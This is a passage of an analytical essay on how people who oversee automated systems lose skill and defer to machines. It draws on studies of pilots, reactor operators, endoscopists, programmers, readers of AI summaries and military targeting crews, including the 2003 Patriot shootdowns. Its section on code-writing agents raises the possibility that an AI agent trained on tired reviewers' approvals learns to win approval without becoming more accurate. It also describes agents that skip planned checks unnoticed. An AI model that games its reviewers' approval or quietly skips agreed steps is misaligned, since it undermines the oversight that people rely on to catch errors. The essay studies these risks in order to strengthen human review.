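Evidence on pilots' hand-flying suggests that a targeting staff's veterans may not keep their skills. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, gave 66 pilots at one airline a hard test in a Boeing 737 simulator. They had to approach a runway by hand with one engine out, in a crosswind and cloud, and then abandon the landing. Examiners rated 22 percent of them as tolerable but notably weaker than the airline wanted, although all of them had just passed their licence check.

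Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their speed more steadily (a correlation of 0.44) and moved the controls more smoothly. The average was three such approaches. Total flying hours had no significant relation to any measure of performance. Ebbatson tested about 74 measures across the three parts of the flight, and 12 of them were significant, compared with the four or so expected by chance.

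Pilots partly choose how often they fly by hand, and good pilots may do it more because they enjoy it, so a correlation between practice and skill doesn't show that practice improves skill. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, partly avoided this problem by comparing short-haul with long-haul crews, since long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month however much they enjoy flying by hand. Among 126 randomly selected airline pilots, the long-haul crews flew a manual approach less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school. Airlines do not assign pilots to long-haul routes at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

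Both studies measured hand-eye skill, which is supposed to last longest. If a pilot's thousands of earlier flying hours do not preserve it, an analyst's years of building packages may not preserve her judgment of informants either. A commander would learn more about what she can do unaided from how many packages she has built this year than from how long she has served.

### How fast skills fade

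*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), a meta-analysis of 189 results from 53 articles, is the usual reference for how quickly people lose skills they don't use. Right after training, the loss was 0.01 standard deviations, or practically nothing. After more than a year without use, it was 1.4 standard deviations, which means that the average person then did worse than about 92 percent of people had done before the break.

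The loss also varied by type of task. It was 1.00 on tasks that called for accuracy and 0.32 on tasks that called for speed, and mental skills faded faster than physical ones. Checking a target package is mental work that calls for accuracy, so it belongs with the skills that fade faster.

Another review, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, covers 111 results and puts the average loss at only 0.38. For gaps longer than a day, the losses ranged from 0.24 to 0.84 without rising steadily with the length of the gap. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which analyses 1,344 results on skills that involve movement, notes that earlier reviews had few studies to work with, most of them on short gaps. The figure of 1.4 for a year or more is therefore rough, and a targeting staff could not use it to calculate how many months an analyst can safely go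 without building a package.

These reviews cover people who stopped using a skill. An analyst who reviews packages still works with the same kind of material, so her situation is closer to the one Volz (2018) studied in *Cognitive skill degradation*. Six experienced pilots first described how they plan a flight. They thought calculation and estimation were the skills most likely to fade. They liked to let a program do the exact calculations while they made a rough estimate, so that they would notice if the program's answer looked wrong.

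Students with no flying experience learned to work out headings, speeds and fuel with a circular slide rule, practising until they got every question right. After a first test they came back every two weeks, and 46 of the 59 completed all five sessions. One group always used the slide rule, another alternated between it and a computer version, and the third used the computer for the three middle sessions. Everyone used the slide rule in the last session.

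| Group | Time since last use of the slide rule | Correct at first test | Correct at last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always by hand | 2 weeks | 70% | 50% |
| Alternating | 4 weeks | 83% | 47% |
| Computer in between | 8 weeks | 77% | 37% |

The computer group lost 40 percentage points and the hand group 20, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.045). The computer group also found the last test harder than the first. Using the computer version clearly did not serve as practice for the slide rule. The experiment cannot show that it was worse than no practice at all, because no group went the eight weeks without practice.

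The hand group's score dropped by the second session and then stayed level, no matter how often the students repeated the task. Nobody told them which answers were wrong. Analysts often lack this feedback too, because a staff may never learn whether a building held missiles. Exercises to maintain analysts' skill would need cases with known answers and someone to go through the mistakes with them.

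Students who learned a skill a few weeks earlier will forget it faster than professionals who have used it for years. The best evidence on professionals is *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It compared three groups of eight airline pilots, one current, one that had not flown for 6 to 12 months, and one that had not flown for 12 to 24 months. Each pilot flew seven scenarios between Phoenix and Los Angeles. Collecting information, combining it and estimating seemed more likely to suffer from time away than predicting, planning and communicating. Pilots away for more than a year did the first three slightly less often.

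Collecting and combining information are the tasks an agent would take over from the analyst. But the ranking of skills is tentative because each group had only eight pilots, and Lubold and colleagues concluded that time away was not the only cause of the losses. Pilots' knowledge of how the autopilot and the navigation computer work also faded. Targeting staff might similarly need practice with the agent, as well as without it, to remember what it searches and what it leaves out.

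### What aviation and nuclear regulators require

Regulators have long assumed that pilots need more than a licence to stay competent. Casner and colleagues describe the US limits for ordinary pilots, who can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but only six months if they want to fly on instruments. The shorter limit matches the research on forgetting, because instrument flying demands more thinking.

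Gan and Gan summarise the US rules for airline pilots and reactor operators. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months. An operator who falls short must do the job under supervision for 40 hours before returning to duty. Every year, operators also take an operating test and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

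The airline rule counts takeoffs and landings, which give pilots little practice in the skills Casner's pilots struggled with, such as keeping track of a route without the computer and working out which instrument is wrong. The reactor rules cover more. Many of the required shifts will be uneventful, but the yearly test and emergency drills make operators deal with faults they would seldom see at work.

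In 2013 the FAA, citing an increase in handling errors, encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but it did not find out whether they did. According to Gan and Gan, the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General reported in 2016 that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who monitor automation stay proficient at flying by hand. The audit also found that the agency could not easily determine how often pilots flew manually. An armed force could easily make the same mistake if it told its analysts to build some targeting packages themselves but kept no record of who did.

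Gan and Gan propose adapting the reactor rules to people who check automated work. Each checker would do a minimum amount of unaided checking, regularly take an unaided test on cases with known answers, and work under supervision for a while if she fell below the minimum. For targeting staff, this would go well beyond a qualification exam, which measures what an analyst could do on the day she took it.

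### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

Without a rule, an organisation may not maintain its people's skills, even if it suffers all the harm from their errors. Gan and Gan's model, mentioned earlier, shows step by step how this can happen, but its inputs are invented, so its results are not data.

It starts from signal detection theory, which the earlier example of a reviewer with a threshold also used. Evidence about whether an item contains an error comes from three sources: what anyone could see without special training (*b*), the skill of the human checkers (*s*) and the automated checker (*c*). The model treats these as independent and adds them up. If people wrongly object to 5 percent of sound items, the share of errors they catch is

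Φ(√(*b* + *s* + *c*) − 1.645),

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets.

Each extra unit of evidence helps less when there is already a lot of it. In Gan and Gan's illustration, *b* is 0.25, the weakest automated checker contributes 2.25 and the best contributes 16. Under their formula, the first unit of human skill raises the detection rate by about 11 percentage points alongside the weakest checker, a quarter of a point alongside the best, and 17 points when the automated checker is out of action.

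Skill costs money to keep, since practice means doing work by hand that the machine would do faster. In the illustration, skill shrinks by 15 percent per period unless people practise or train. The organisation keeps paying for skill as long as each additional unit prevents enough harm to cover its cost. With the best checker, it stops at a low level of skill, because skill adds almost nothing on ordinary days and the checker is out of action only a fifth of the time.

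| | Weakest automated checker | Best automated checker |
|---|---|---|
| Share of routine work kept for practice | All | None |
| Human skill (*s*) after a long spell without failures | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8% | 71.5% |
| Errors missed on average over the long run | 15.0% | 8.8% |

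The organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors overall, and nearly all of its extra risk comes early in a breakdown, before retraining takes effect.

A legal minimum would require organisations to keep some skill however rare breakdowns are. Suppose a regulator required every organisation to be able to catch at least half of all errors without its checker. In the illustration, this would raise costs by about 15 percent for the organisation with the best checker, but not for those with poorer checkers, which already keep that much skill. The model gives a reason for rules like those for reactor operators, and suggests that they matter most where the automation is most reliable.

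The organisation must also start with more skill than it immediately needs. In Gan and Gan's example, staff lose 10 percent of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To have 1 unit of skill left by the fourth decision, the organisation must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 units. Promising to retrain people after the agent fails would not help with the packages that arrive before the training takes effect.

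The model's main result may not apply to a targeting staff, because it depends on the checker being a substitute for human skill. Some tools instead make an expert more valuable. An agent might find ten more informants' reports that only an experienced analyst can interpret, and a good tool of this kind would give the staff a reason to keep more skill. The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has stopped working. The agent that relies on a 26-month-old clinic entry is still running, so nobody would call in the practised staff. Maintained skill would help only if reviewers also used it on ordinary days.

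No one has shown that the mechanism operates in practice, either. Gan and Gan acknowledge this about their own evidence, mainly the pilot studies and a study of endoscopists whose unaided detection fell after they began using AI. Those results fit the model, but pilots could lose the same skills at an airline that had never weighed the cost of practice.

To find out, an organisation would have to test the same people without the machine, repeatedly, over a long period. The tests would need to be large. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 flawed and 100 sound cases measures skill with a standard error of about 0.8 on the scale in the table. An organisation that had 2.46 units of skill and stopped all practice would lose 0.37 in one period, too little for such a test to detect. A targeting staff could use such a test to find that its analysts had fallen far below the required standard,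 but to catch the decline early it would have to combine many analysts' results or compare tests several periods apart.

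## Endoscopists, programmers and readers of AI summaries

Few researchers have tested the same professionals before and after they began working with AI. Four Polish clinics made this comparison possible because they used AI on some days and not others. Other researchers have studied programmers learning something new and people reading up on an unfamiliar subject. Both groups are more like a new analyst, or a reviewer who receives a finished package, than the pilots and reactor crews are.

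### Polish endoscopists on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. She looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and removes those she finds. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. AI software can help by marking suspected growths on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses records from four centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on. The study compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and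 had almost 28 years of experience on average.

The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies before the change and in 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Lack of practice is an unlikely cause. The doctors did nearly as many colonoscopies without AI in the second period as in the first, and three months is a short time in which to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If so, they were looking less hard, and "deskilling" may be the wrong word. An unaided test should reveal lost skill, but someone who still had the skill and had got used to help would also score low. To tell the two apart, a targeting staff could warn an analyst that the agent had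 checked nothing and then test her again, since an immediate recovery in her score would show that she had not lost the skill.

The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the patients could have differed in other ways. The records did not include how long the doctors spent looking.

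The colonoscopies done with AI give another reason to suspect that the patients had changed. In a randomised trial that Budzyń and colleagues cite, the same software raised detection by about a fifth. If the patients and doctors had stayed the same, the rate with AI should have been about 34 percent. It was 25.3 percent, lower than the doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Either the doctors had declined so far that the software could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues favour a decline among the doctors, and suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because doctors in those trials do worse than usual when the AI is off.

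The fall was also uneven, with five of the 19 doctors accounting for about two-thirds of it. Those five had started with a high rate, 37.5 percent, and an unusually high rate tends to drop towards the average anyway. The lead researchers called the study "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to letters about it.

### A Norwegian trial that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

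The table gives the Polish study's percentages for adenomas and the Norwegian study's for polyps (growths of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall of up to about 5 percentage points or a rise of up to about 2. The trial is therefore evidence against a fall as large as the Polish one, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

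The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once the AI is gone, which fits the idea that the Polish doctors had changed their habits rather than lost their skill. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and never formed a habit of relying on it. Another study that Pedersen and colleagues discuss found no decline in unaided detection over three years of AI use, although the doctors may have been improving with experience.

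A targeting staff would be more like the Polish clinics, since its analysts would keep using the agent. If the harm comes from a habit that fades when analysts stop using the agent, occasional days without it might help less than a longer break, because analysts would still have the habit on those days. Neither study tested how long the break would need to be.

### Searching a bowel and searching a satellite image

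An endoscopist and an imagery analyst both search a cluttered picture for something small that is usually absent. They have to choose where to look and then identify what they see, and experience helps with both tasks. An analyst who can recognize a hospital tent will still miss one if she never examines that part of the image.

Software that marks suspicious spots can change where people look. Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists who wrote to the journal about the Polish study, describe an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the bowel wall when AI was on. They take this to mean that doctors wait for the software to mark something instead of searching systematically. In the warehouse case, an agent might mark the trucks and the loading door. An analyst used to such markings could examine both closely and never look at the clinic's yard.

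In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) object that doctors may spend the attention AI frees on other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals schedule practice without AI and measure performance with and without it separately. An analyst might likewise spend less time finding buildings and more time asking who uses them, which could improve the package.

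Reviewing a package differs from endoscopy in two ways. A reviewer can go back over a satellite image, while an endoscopist sees each stretch of bowel only briefly. But an endoscopist steers the camera herself, whereas a reviewer searches images that the agent has already chosen.

### Programmers who had a new library to learn

The experienced endoscopists already knew their job when the AI arrived. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, looked at people who were still learning. The participants were 52 programmers, mostly junior, who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All had to complete short programming tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could answer questions and write the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

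The programmers without AI averaged 67 percent and those with the assistant averaged 50 percent, a statistically significant difference. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code does not work. The programmers without AI had to fix more errors during the tasks, so they had practised what those questions tested. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, but that difference was not statistically significant.

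How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six patterns. People averaged below 40 percent if they had the assistant write everything, began on their own but handed over more and more, or kept asking it to fix their errors. They averaged 65 percent or more if they had it write code and then questioned it until they understood, asked for explanations along with the code, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. This last group was also the second fastest, behind those who had it write everything.

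This is encouraging, but the six patterns together covered about two dozen people, and the researchers did not assign anyone to a pattern. People who ask why something works may learn more under any conditions. To test whether the habit itself helps, an experimenter would have to tell some beginners to ask only about concepts and others to delegate.

A new analyst doing the equivalent would ask the agent how satellite images show that a building stores missiles, then assess the warehouse herself. She would do most of the work the agent was supposed to save her. An agent that delivers a whole package encourages delegation more than the assistant in the experiment did, because it leaves her no unfinished task to work on.

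### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Gan and Gan point out that the programming experiment is evidence about how people form a skill, not how they lose one. This matters because a veteran who has lost a skill and a newcomer who never had it may score the same on an unaided test but need different remedies.

A tester can compare a veteran with her own earlier level. The veteran may also recognise that she has become slow, remember what a proper check involves, and benefit from a short refresher. If a newcomer has only ever reviewed packages, she may not know that informants' dates need checking against each other, and a refresher course can't restore a skill she never learned. Because she has no earlier level for comparison, the tester has to compare her with people who trained without the agent, and they will become harder to find each year.

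Bainbridge's warning about later generations of operators applies here. As analysts who had never built packages replaced those who had, the staff's average unaided score would fall even if no individual had lost any skill. A study that retested only the same people would miss that fall, so the staff also needs to test each new group of analysts at the same point in their careers.

AI does not always stop people from acquiring a skill. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they used it, and after it was removed they did no worse than they had at the start. But by then they had about another year of experience, and they might have improved more without the AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists trained with AI to others trained conventionally and reported better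 quality measures for the AI-trained group, though it covered only six doctors. A detection aid might plausibly teach where a code-writing assistant does not, because it marks a spot on the bowel wall and the trainee still has to look and decide whether the spot is a growth.

New analysts might therefore learn more from an agent that marks what deserves attention and lets them make the finding themselves, though the force would have to accept slower work from them. This would be much like the aid without recommendations proposed for pilots.

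### Reading a summary instead of the sources

Melumad and Yun (2025) came closest to comparing a package reviewer with a package builder, in *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning*. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can answer a question by combining many sources into one summary, whereas a web search returns links that the person has to open and compare to work out an answer.

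In seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants, people learned about an everyday subject, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, either with a language model or without one. They then wrote advice for a friend. People who had used the language model felt that they had learned less deeply and were less personally invested in their advice. Their advice was shorter, contained fewer facts and was more like other people's. Readers who did not know how the writers had done their research found this advice less helpful and were less inclined to follow it.

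Melumad and Yun ran one experiment in which the summary and the web pages presented the same facts, to rule out the possibility that the summaries had simply contained less information. In another, everyone used Google, but some people saw its AI-written overview and others saw ordinary links. The difference remained both times. The researchers attribute it to summary readers not having to find and combine sources themselves. We would expect the same from the generation effect.

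Their experiment with links is even more relevant to target packages. People who received summaries with live links to web pages still reported shallower knowledge than people who had searched for themselves. The links in the warehouse package may therefore not be enough to give its reviewer the knowledge that comes from building it.

These results show that someone can receive the same facts and end up with less to say about them. If the lawyer asks about the clinic, a reviewer may give a less detailed answer than a builder would, even when the package is complete. The results do not show that she would miss an error, because nobody in these experiments had to find a false statement in the summary, and short advice can be correct. People reading about gardening also have little at stake and no training in the subject, whereas a reviewer knows that someone may die if she is careless.

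Two of the measures, the feeling of having learned less and the effort put into the advice, are self-reports. The advice is firmer evidence, because other people read it without knowing where it came from. A targeting staff could run a similar comparison by having some analysts build a package and others read it, then asking both groups the questions a lawyer would ask. The readers should get every fact the builders used. Otherwise, they might do poorly only because the package was missing something.

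### Reviewers of code that agents wrote

Programmers who supervise coding agents already do much of what a package reviewer would do. The agent searches the existing code, decides what to change and writes the new code, and the programmer approves it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this supervision wears down the abilities it requires. They describe developers as "cognitively distant from the code they must review", which makes even simple problems hard to find and fix.

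The paper argues a position and reports no new data. The phrase about distance comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an interview study of 17 developers. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Samir Passi worked on both papers, so the position paper adds no independent support. The interviews are good evidence of what experienced users find difficult. For example, some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. But the researchers did not measure how many errors the developers missed, or how well they knew code they had reviewed compared with code they had written.

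*Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 coding-agent users. Twelve were concerned about losing their understanding of their own code, and thirteen about subtle bugs getting through review. These concerns are consistent with a loss of understanding but don't measure it, and people can misjudge such a loss in either direction. The air traffic controllers described earlier did not notice that their awareness had fallen, while programmers may feel distant from code that they could still check competently.

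Usage data give a less one-sided picture than the interviews. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, a coding agent, let it act without asking more often than beginners do, but also interrupt it more often. They may have stopped reading routine requests and started watching for signs of trouble, which could be a sensible use of attention. The paper also notes that code reviewers struggled to understand other people's changes before agents wrote any code. So some of the problem comes from reviewing itself, as with the monitoring pilots.

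Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that developers set limits beforehand, plan the task with the agent and watch it as it runs, as well as reviewing the finished work. An analyst could similarly agree on a plan with the agent and insist that it include a search for evidence of overnight patients. She would then know what to look for in the package. However, some developers assumed that the agent would follow its plan, and an analyst who assumed the same would not notice if it skipped that search.

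Mitchell and colleagues describe a further danger that pilots did not face with an autopilot. Companies train AI systems partly on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve packages that are fluent and easy to skim, and developers use those approvals to train the next version, the agent may become better at getting approval without becoming more accurate. Mitchell and colleagues raise this as a possibility and have not observed it in targeting or in code review. A force could reduce the risk by training the agent only on packages that someone had checked against the original sources.

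## Military tests: simulated targeting tasks and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The people who read AI summaries about gardening did not have to find mistakes in them. Other experiments have used tasks closer to targeting, in which a person makes decisions with an aid that sometimes gives bad advice. American Patriot crews faced this situation during the 2003 Iraq war, when their missiles shot down two friendly aircraft.

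Much of this evidence concerns automation bias. A person makes an error of commission by following a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing a problem the machine did not flag. Commission errors are easier to study because experimenters only have to supply bad advice and count how many people follow it.

### Which unit should fire at which target

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 volunteers, not serving officers, decide which friendly unit should fire at which enemy unit. The volunteers had to choose quickly while keeping up with another task. They worked sometimes by hand and sometimes with one of four aids. One aid only listed the possible pairings with the figures needed to compare them. The other three made recommendations. One ranked all the pairings, one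 showed the best few, and one showed only the best.

The aids were right 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in the other. People decided faster than they did by hand when the aids were right, but made worse decisions when the aids were wrong. At 80 percent reliability, bad advice from any of the three recommending aids reduced accuracy more than an error by the aid that only organised information. At 60 percent, errors by the information aid reduced accuracy too.

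This is better evidence about wrong recommendations than the flight planners' handling of the third storm, because each person made many decisions. It also separates deference from the other two problems fairly well, because the volunteers could do the task by hand and had the raw information on the screen. Time pressure explains part of the result, since nobody can check everything in a few seconds. But blindly following an aid that is right 80 percent of the time makes sense only for someone who would be right less often alone.

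The ranked list is the most awkward result for designers of targeting agents. It showed every option and only ranked them, yet it misled people more than the plain list did. An agent that ranks targets by confidence and lets the staff choose which to strike could have the same effect.

Rovira and colleagues recommended that designers who cannot guarantee reliable advice should organise information instead, or give people tools for inspecting the raw data. This recommendation is harder to follow with an agent that assembles evidence, because the agent decides what to include, whereas their information aid listed all the possible pairings. If the agent leaves out the second informant, the reviewer gets a misleading picture even if the agent recommends nothing.

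Both levels of reliability were also far below what a force would accept. People who use an aid that is wrong one time in five often see that it can be wrong, so a more reliable aid might mislead them more when it fails. There is a hint of this in the experiment, because the difference between the recommending aids and the information aid appeared at the higher reliability. But the gauge experiment found no such effect of reliability, and neither experiment tested an aid that was right 99 times in 100.

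### Missiles that can change target in flight

The US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk is a cruise missile that an operator can send to a different target after launch. Cummings and Guerlain used a decision ladder to plan an interface for supervising several of these missiles. A decision ladder is a diagram of the steps in a control task and what the person knows after each step. It helped them find steps to automate and, equally important in their view, steps that should not be automated.

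In their later experiment, people supervising 16 missiles performed worse and had lower situation awareness than people supervising 8 or 12, according to Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. This held whether new targets arrived every four minutes or every two. Each combination of missile number and pace had 13 or 14 participants. None of them steered a missile, so supervising 16 was enough on its own to overload people.

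The experiment compared different amounts of supervision and had no group that did the whole job by hand, so it shows a limit on capacity, not the out-of-the-loop problem. The figure of 16 would not apply to target packages, because a missile keeps flying while the operator looks at another, but a package for a planned strike can wait. An officer handling several moving targets at once would be in much the same position as the missile operators.

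Cummings and colleagues also describe early results from military personnel who matched missiles to missions on two displays. One display gave detailed information and did only basic filtering, and users generally found it too much work. The other showed the information graphically and used a search algorithm to narrow the choices, but users felt it did not give them enough detail to understand the problem completely. These results are users' opinions rather than error counts, but a reviewer who receives an agent's conclusions without the underlying facts might well make the same complaint.

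Automation can also improve situation awareness. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, simulated a reconnaissance mission in which one person identified targets from a drone, directed a ground robot, answered radio calls and watched a map for changes. Targets disappeared if the person did not identify them within six seconds. During the mission, the researchers asked questions such as whether a certain sector contained enemy troops.

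People who had software to recognise a drone's targets knew more about the situation, noticed more changes on the map and had a lower workload than people who did everything by hand. Workload and the ability to notice changes improved more when the software switched on only after a person had begun to miss changes. The 16 participants in a preliminary experiment used to set the difficulty were aged 18 to 26, so this was not a test of experienced staff.

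The result fits Kaber and Endsley's explanation of the experiment with the coloured boxes, in which overloaded people understood more when a machine took some of the work. Here the software took one of four tasks, and people could see the identified targets on the map. An agent that located trucks might help a busy analyst in the same way. It would help less if it also decided what the trucks were carrying, because she needs to understand that judgment.

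People can miss changes on a busy display even without automation. Parasuraman and colleagues cite an experiment by Durlach in which people watched a military map for icons that changed position. They normally noticed 79 percent of the changes, but only 37 percent when a distraction, such as a closing window, occurred at the same moment. Someone who closes a target file just as a vehicle enters the clinic's yard could miss the vehicle for the same reason.

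### Pilots who kept control of the weapon

Many people take human control to mean that a machine may find the target but a person must fire. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested that arrangement with 12 professional pilots from general and commercial aviation. Their flying experience ranged from just under 100 to 5,500 hours and averaged 1,183. Hancock describes none of them as military.

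The pilots flew a simulated aircraft along a path, watched five lights and four gauges, and dealt with about one ground target a minute. The targets were cubes, spheres and pyramids, and each shape required a different weapon. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and selected a weapon, and the pilot checked the choice and fired. With full automation, the computer also fired, and the pilot had to report how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly. The computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target in each automated trial.

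Hancock reports only one failure to spot the computer's mistake under full automation, and the pilots also did nearly perfectly by hand. Scores that high left little room to find a difference in targeting. The experiment also collected no targeting decisions from pilots under full automation, because the computer made them all.

Hancock nevertheless concludes that pilots should keep control of weapon release. His main evidence is that they responded to the lights and gauges in 3.28 seconds with partial automation and 3.81 seconds with full automation. A half-second difference on a different task is weak support for a rule about weapons. Hancock also says that pilots followed the flight path most accurately under full automation and least accurately by hand. If so, firing the weapon themselves made their flying somewhat less accurate. But that result is hard to use because the average errors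 he gives, 1.19 for manual flight and 1.37 for automated flight, show manual flight as more accurate.

The pilots' alertness has limited relevance to target packages, because cubes and spheres are easy to tell apart, whereas a missile store can look exactly like a plumbing wholesaler's warehouse. The experiment measured neither situation awareness nor lost skill. Hancock had told the pilots that he would ask them how many targets the computer got right, and they paid attention to it. A targeting staff could similarly tell its reviewers that someone will question them about the evidence in some of the packages they approve. This may help and would be easy to try, but the experiment had too few errors to show how well it would work.

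### Soldiers who were wary of the AI

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest military study in this group, found distrust where many people had expected too much trust. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published it online in July 2026, and the security writer Bruce Schneier posted its abstract in August (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*).

The researchers built a realistic copy of an AI system that supports targeting decisions and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were reluctant to rely on the algorithm's advice, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. The researchers call this reluctance algorithmic aversion. It weakened when the system gave fuller explanations of its recommendations, which, according to the researchers, also made people consider the recommendations more thoughtfully.

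This counts against the claim that soldiers will approve whatever an AI suggests, but it does not show that they approve the right strikes. A reviewer can distrust a system without being able to tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. Suppose a system recommends 100 strikes, ten of them wrong, and such a reviewer rejects 30 at random. On average, she stops three wrong strikes and 27 sound ones, and approves seven wrong ones.

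In signal detection theory, aversion moves the threshold at which a reviewer objects, and it can do so without making her better at detecting flaws. Explanations might improve her detection or just make her object less. If an agent uses the 26-month-old entry to explain convincingly why the clinic is empty, reducing her aversion makes her less likely to object when she should. To find out which effect explanations have, experimenters would have to include wrong recommendations and compare how often people reject them with how often they reject sound ones.

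A study participant judging a few strike scenarios is also in a different position from a reviewer who has approved two hundred sound packages. One reader of Schneier's post wondered whether participants had behaved differently because they knew they were being studied. The reader quoted the paper's mention of reports that many operators of an Israeli targeting system approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The study's results and those reports could both be accurate, because people may start out wary and relax once a system has been right many times.

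The Australian Army Research Centre describes a project that recorded what people did in realistic simulations where they had to choose whether to use lethal force. Its researchers found that people working with an AI aid may not always consider the aid's data, although most research assumes that they do. Ignoring the aid can be as harmful as deferring to it. If the agent correctly reports tents in the clinic's yard but the reviewer has stopped reading its warnings, she will approve the same strike.

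Scepticism also gives little protection when the number of targets grows. An essay published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) discusses how people respond to recommendations separately from the speed and scale at which AI lets armed forces find and attack lawful targets. A staff that approves ten times as many packages, with the same share of errors and the same detection rate, will carry out ten times as many mistaken strikes, an increase that a survey of the staff's trust in the system would not reveal.

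### The Tornado and the F/A-18

The Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. Cummings and colleagues describe a semi-automatic mode, in which the operator must approve a launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system launches unless the operator stops it within about 15 seconds. They write that crews usually left it in automatic.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot shot down a British Tornado GR4 returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Two days later, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery's radar after receiving a warning that a hostile radar was targeting him. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning from a mission, killing the pilot.

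The UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss in 2004. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The computer had classified the descending Tornado as one. The crew sent an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The inquiry found several contributing causes:

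| Cause | How it affected the crew |
|---|---|
| The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world | A jet descending to land fitted them |
| The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit | The crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace |
| The Tornado's transponder probably was not working, and the battery lacked one set of identification codes | The challenge could not show that the aircraft was friendly |
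| Training concentrated on generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or on false alarms | The crew had little practice in recognising a wrong classification |

The inquiry concluded that the crew had followed their rules for self-defence. The crew made a check and then chose to launch, which complicates the usual account that operators passively let a machine fire. They also had longer than the 15 seconds that Cummings and colleagues give for a veto in automatic mode.

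However, their check could not distinguish a missile from a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, because neither would have answered the challenge. The silence was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, particularly with so many friendly aircraft in the air. Similarly, when the warehouse reviewer finds no mention of overnight patients in the file, she cannot tell whether there are none or the agent did not look.

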